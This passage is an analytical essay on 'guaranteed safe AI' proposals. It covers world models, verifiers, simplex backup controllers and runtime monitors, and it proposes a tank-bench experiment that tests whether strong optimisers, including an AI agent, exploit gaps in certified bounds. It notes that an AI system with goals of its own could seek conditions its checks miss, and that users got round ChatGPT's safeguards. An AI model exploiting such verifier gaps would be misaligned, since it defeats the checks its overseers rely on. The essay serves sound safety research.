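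Having only one correct answer doesn't protect against an error in the world model, though. Suppose the owner of the tank with the float valve asks for the highest setting at which the surrogate's level stays at or below 1.55 m. The only correct answer is 0.31, and a verifier can confirm it. At that setting, the real water rises toward 1.8 m and overflows the rim at 1.6 m. The system had no other correct answer to give, so the question alone led to the region where the model is wrong.

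Another idea from Dalrymple and colleagues works better here. They require a specification to have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely and gains nothing from further optimisation. An owner who asks for a steady 1 m of water gets the setting 0.2, which keeps the tank where the surrogate is exact. The owner gives up the extra water, and a company whose competitors ask for the maximum may not want to give up the equivalent.

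Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about restricting AI systems to being tools, arguing that somebody will turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, written as robot commands, and running the result. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied under Ammann's post that an AI system which accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work allows a proof that a solution is correct and unique. Nobody in the discussion estimated that fraction, which would show how much valuable work the restriction excludes.

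### Short horizons and something to fall back on

If each step of a system multiplies small differences, errors in its model compound. When a difference doubles at every step, a model with a thousandth of the error stays useful for only about ten more steps. Ammann largely accepts this limit by restricting the approach to fields that people understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. The restriction may be slightly too strict, because a system's behavior can be bounded even when it can't be predicted. Nobody can predict a double pendulum's path for long, but conservation of energy still limits how fast it can swing.

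Dickson expects guarantees over short periods at best. Ammann addresses this with the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller that nobody has to understand with a simple backup. At each step, the verifier checks only that the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the advanced controller is safe forever.

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 40 m to stop. The advanced controller can take any action as long as the next step or two leave at least the stopping distance for the car's speed at that point. Otherwise the brakes take over. The verifier has to predict the advanced controller's behaviour for only a fraction of a second.

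This is a strong answer where a good backup exists, but the backup needs an accurate model of its own, as the tank's drain did. On ice that slows the car by only 1 m/s every second, the car needs 200 m to stop, so the check was wrong to let it come within 40 m. Many uses of AI have no equivalent of braking. Nobody can recall a published design for a weapon, or undo advice that thousands of people have followed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem when they note that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road isn't safe.

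The recovery condition does solve a problem that Liu and colleagues raise, that a series of individually safe steps can add up to an unsafe result. For example, an AI agent that buys supplies could empty a company's bank account through purchases that are each reasonable. Checking each purchase separately would miss this, but checking that the company can still pay wages after each purchase would stop the agent in time, provided that someone had thought to include wages in the check.

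### Harm in the model's variables

A tank's safety specification is easy to write because the harm, an overflow, is a value of the state variable. Hardly any of the harms people fear from AI can be specified this way. Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues defend the approach but concede that it suits chatbots poorly. Ammann doesn't expect it to produce safe ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain that no one could list the facts about the world that determine whether advice is harmful.

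Learned world models make the problem worse, because engineers don't choose the models' variables. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict rewards may discard whatever doesn't affect the reward, including things that matter for safety. Mootz and colleagues' filter accepted pushes into a block that its world model had left out. To state a rule about people using such a model, engineers have to train another network to recognise a person from the model's internal numbers, and then measure that network's errors too.

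The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a conservative test would be enough. It would model how each of a virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no interaction lets the virus into the cell, the test would show that it can't infect people. She admits that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

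Her test rightly states the specification in variables that a model could handle, but it misses some hazards. A virus that kills wheat would pass, and so might a gene that lets a harmless bacterium produce a toxin. In Omohundro's version, a biosafety board approves a fixed list of sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else, so the proof doesn't involve biology. Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply to that theorem, but the board then has to judge which sequences are safe for humans.

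People are the hardest case. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. Another reader suggested assuming that a person is safe as long as the system has sent them fewer than some number of bits. Nobody knows that number, as the reader says, and a thousand hostile bits in one minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. The tank's 2 cm tolerance came from a calculation and a gauge, but we have no comparable way to set a limit for people.

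Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed fields when arguing for feasibility but near-future AI in general when arguing for importance. Ammann does state the scope plainly. On importance, she argues that many narrow applications, such as verified software for power grids and water supplies, would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do. That is a good reason to fund the narrow applications, but it doesn't make the broad guarantee more feasible.

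### The assurance that testing gives

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the objection that a model could be wrong applies to every approach to AI safety, because every approach relies on assumptions that could be false. With a world model, those assumptions are at least written down. They give good examples of what testing misses. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

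The bridges are evidence for the value of understanding a system, and somewhat weaker evidence for the value of proofs, since engineers also test their materials and build in wide margins. The fact that everyone makes assumptions doesn't show that all assumptions are equally well supported. Testers assume that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the ones they tried. Someone using a world model has to assume that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the measurements behind the model, and also that the specification covers the harms. In the tank example, the proof didn't raise the percentage that 59 safe runs alone would support.

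Dalrymple and colleagues write that an autonomous car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. By the usual calculation, the confidence in that claim is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes about three million miles without a failure. They add that even this inference can stop holding, for instance if other drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. A proof based on a model of those drivers' earlier behavior would also no longer apply.

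Hatfield-Dodds supports run-time monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is his weakest objection, because a guarantee can be conditional. An engineer with a guarantee of the form "if each step stays within 2 cm of the prediction, the tank won't overflow" knows what to monitor, and Mitsch and Platzer derive the monitor from the proof itself. His remark does fit the name "guaranteed safe", which omits the condition.

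Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests combining untampered hardware with cryptographic authentication, which can tie a certificate to a particular system. That would establish which controller is running, and the faults planted by Szász and colleagues show why this matters. But a warehouse can't be cryptographically signed, so measurements are still needed to show that it matches its model.

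### The missing certificate

For systems that can't be allowed to fail, Ghosh requires that, for every action a model proposes, it either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't. A model that is sometimes confidently wrong therefore fails, even if it is more accurate than one that passes by signaling its limits.

Ghosh finds no accepted way to build a neural model that meets this standard by supplying a bound for the particular question before anyone acts on the answer. The certified networks described earlier don't contradict him, because their bounds rely on the plant's equations or its Lipschitz constant. He considers conformal prediction the most promising way to meet the standard, but it is weakest when a new action takes the system away from the calibration data, which is when a planner needs the bound most. A recent theorem in learning theory shows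 that one training method recovers the world's true hidden variables if they have a Gaussian distribution and change in a simple way with constant noise. This guarantee concerns what the model represents and doesn't limit the error of any one prediction.

In the early 2010s, engineers controlled the cooling of a research data centre with a reduced-order model, which condensed about a hundred temperature readings into ten numbers or fewer and predicted how these would respond to new air-conditioning settings. The method computed a bound on each prediction's error before the prediction was used. The bound was a few percent for conditions within the range of the recorded data and about ten percent outside it, and the engineers relied on predictions only up to some tens of seconds ahead. The system still cut cooling energy by tens of percent compared with cautious fixed settings.

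This is better evidence for the larger proposal than anything its advocates cite from robotics, because the bound decided what the controller was allowed to do on real hardware. The evidence is narrow, though, since the method worked in one building, whose temperatures happened to follow a few simple patterns. Ghosh suggests combining the two approaches by having a learned model propose actions that a simpler verified model can veto. The veto works only where the simple model is valid, so the learned model's ability to handle new situations goes unused there.

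### Where the comparison with control breaks down

Some differences favour the AI proposal. A controller has to choose an input at every step, and the water rises if the controller does nothing. A gatekeeper that checks a proposed drug or a piece of code can usually reject it and leave the world unchanged. Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind, whereas a doctor can't redesign a patient. The gap between model and system is also smallest for software and chips, the field ARIA has turned to.

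Other differences put a learned world model at a disadvantage. The tank's team could run the tank 59 times from random starts, but nobody can draw 59 independent runs from the one economy that exists. People also change their behaviour once they know what a system does. Dalrymple and colleagues say that one should assume conditions will shift, because widespread use of powerful AI creates situations without precedent. An adversary, or an AI system with goals of its own, may also seek out conditions that the records don't cover, which a float valve does not do.

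### A test on a small machine

The racing-car study suggested how to compare controllers with and without proofs. To learn something about AI systems, the same experiment should also vary the strength of the optimiser. It could use connected tanks on a bench, where flooding would do little harm. One team would build the tanks and hide a few features, such as a float valve, from a second team. The second team would record data, train a world model and commit to a certificate stating where the model is valid and how large its error can be there. Optimisers of increasing strength, from random search to a frontier AI agent with full access to the world model, would then design controllers to perform as well as possible while passing the verifier.

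The second team runs the accepted controllers on the tanks. It also runs a sample of the rejected ones, which is safe here, to find out how many were harmless.

| Measurement | Evidence for the larger proposal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs whose error exceeds the certified bound | No more than claimed, for every optimiser | The share grows with the optimiser's strength |
| Harmless controllers that the verifier rejects | Few enough to leave useful ones | Nearly all, except copies of recorded behaviour |
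| A new controller | The old certificate still holds | Each controller needs fresh measurements |
| A second set of tanks | A few measurements adapt the certificate | The work starts again from nothing |
| Spills, compared with a team that only tests | Fewer, for the same number of runs | The same or more |

The first row matters most, and testing it doesn't take many runs. Suppose the certified bound is supposed to hold in at least 95% of runs. If it does, 200 independent runs per optimiser would produce at most about ten violations on average, and the chance of twenty or more would be below 0.3%. If random search produced six violations and the AI agent thirty, the certificate would have failed for the kind of system it was meant to contain.

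A failure would tell us more than a success, because if nobody can certify a learned model of a few tanks against a strong optimiser, there is little reason to expect anyone to certify one of a warehouse. A success would remove that doubt but wouldn't show whether a model can account for people, so a later round should include a person. They could stand at the bench and operate their own tap however they like. The modelling team would first have to list everything that person might do, then use the logs to count how often the person did something not on the list.
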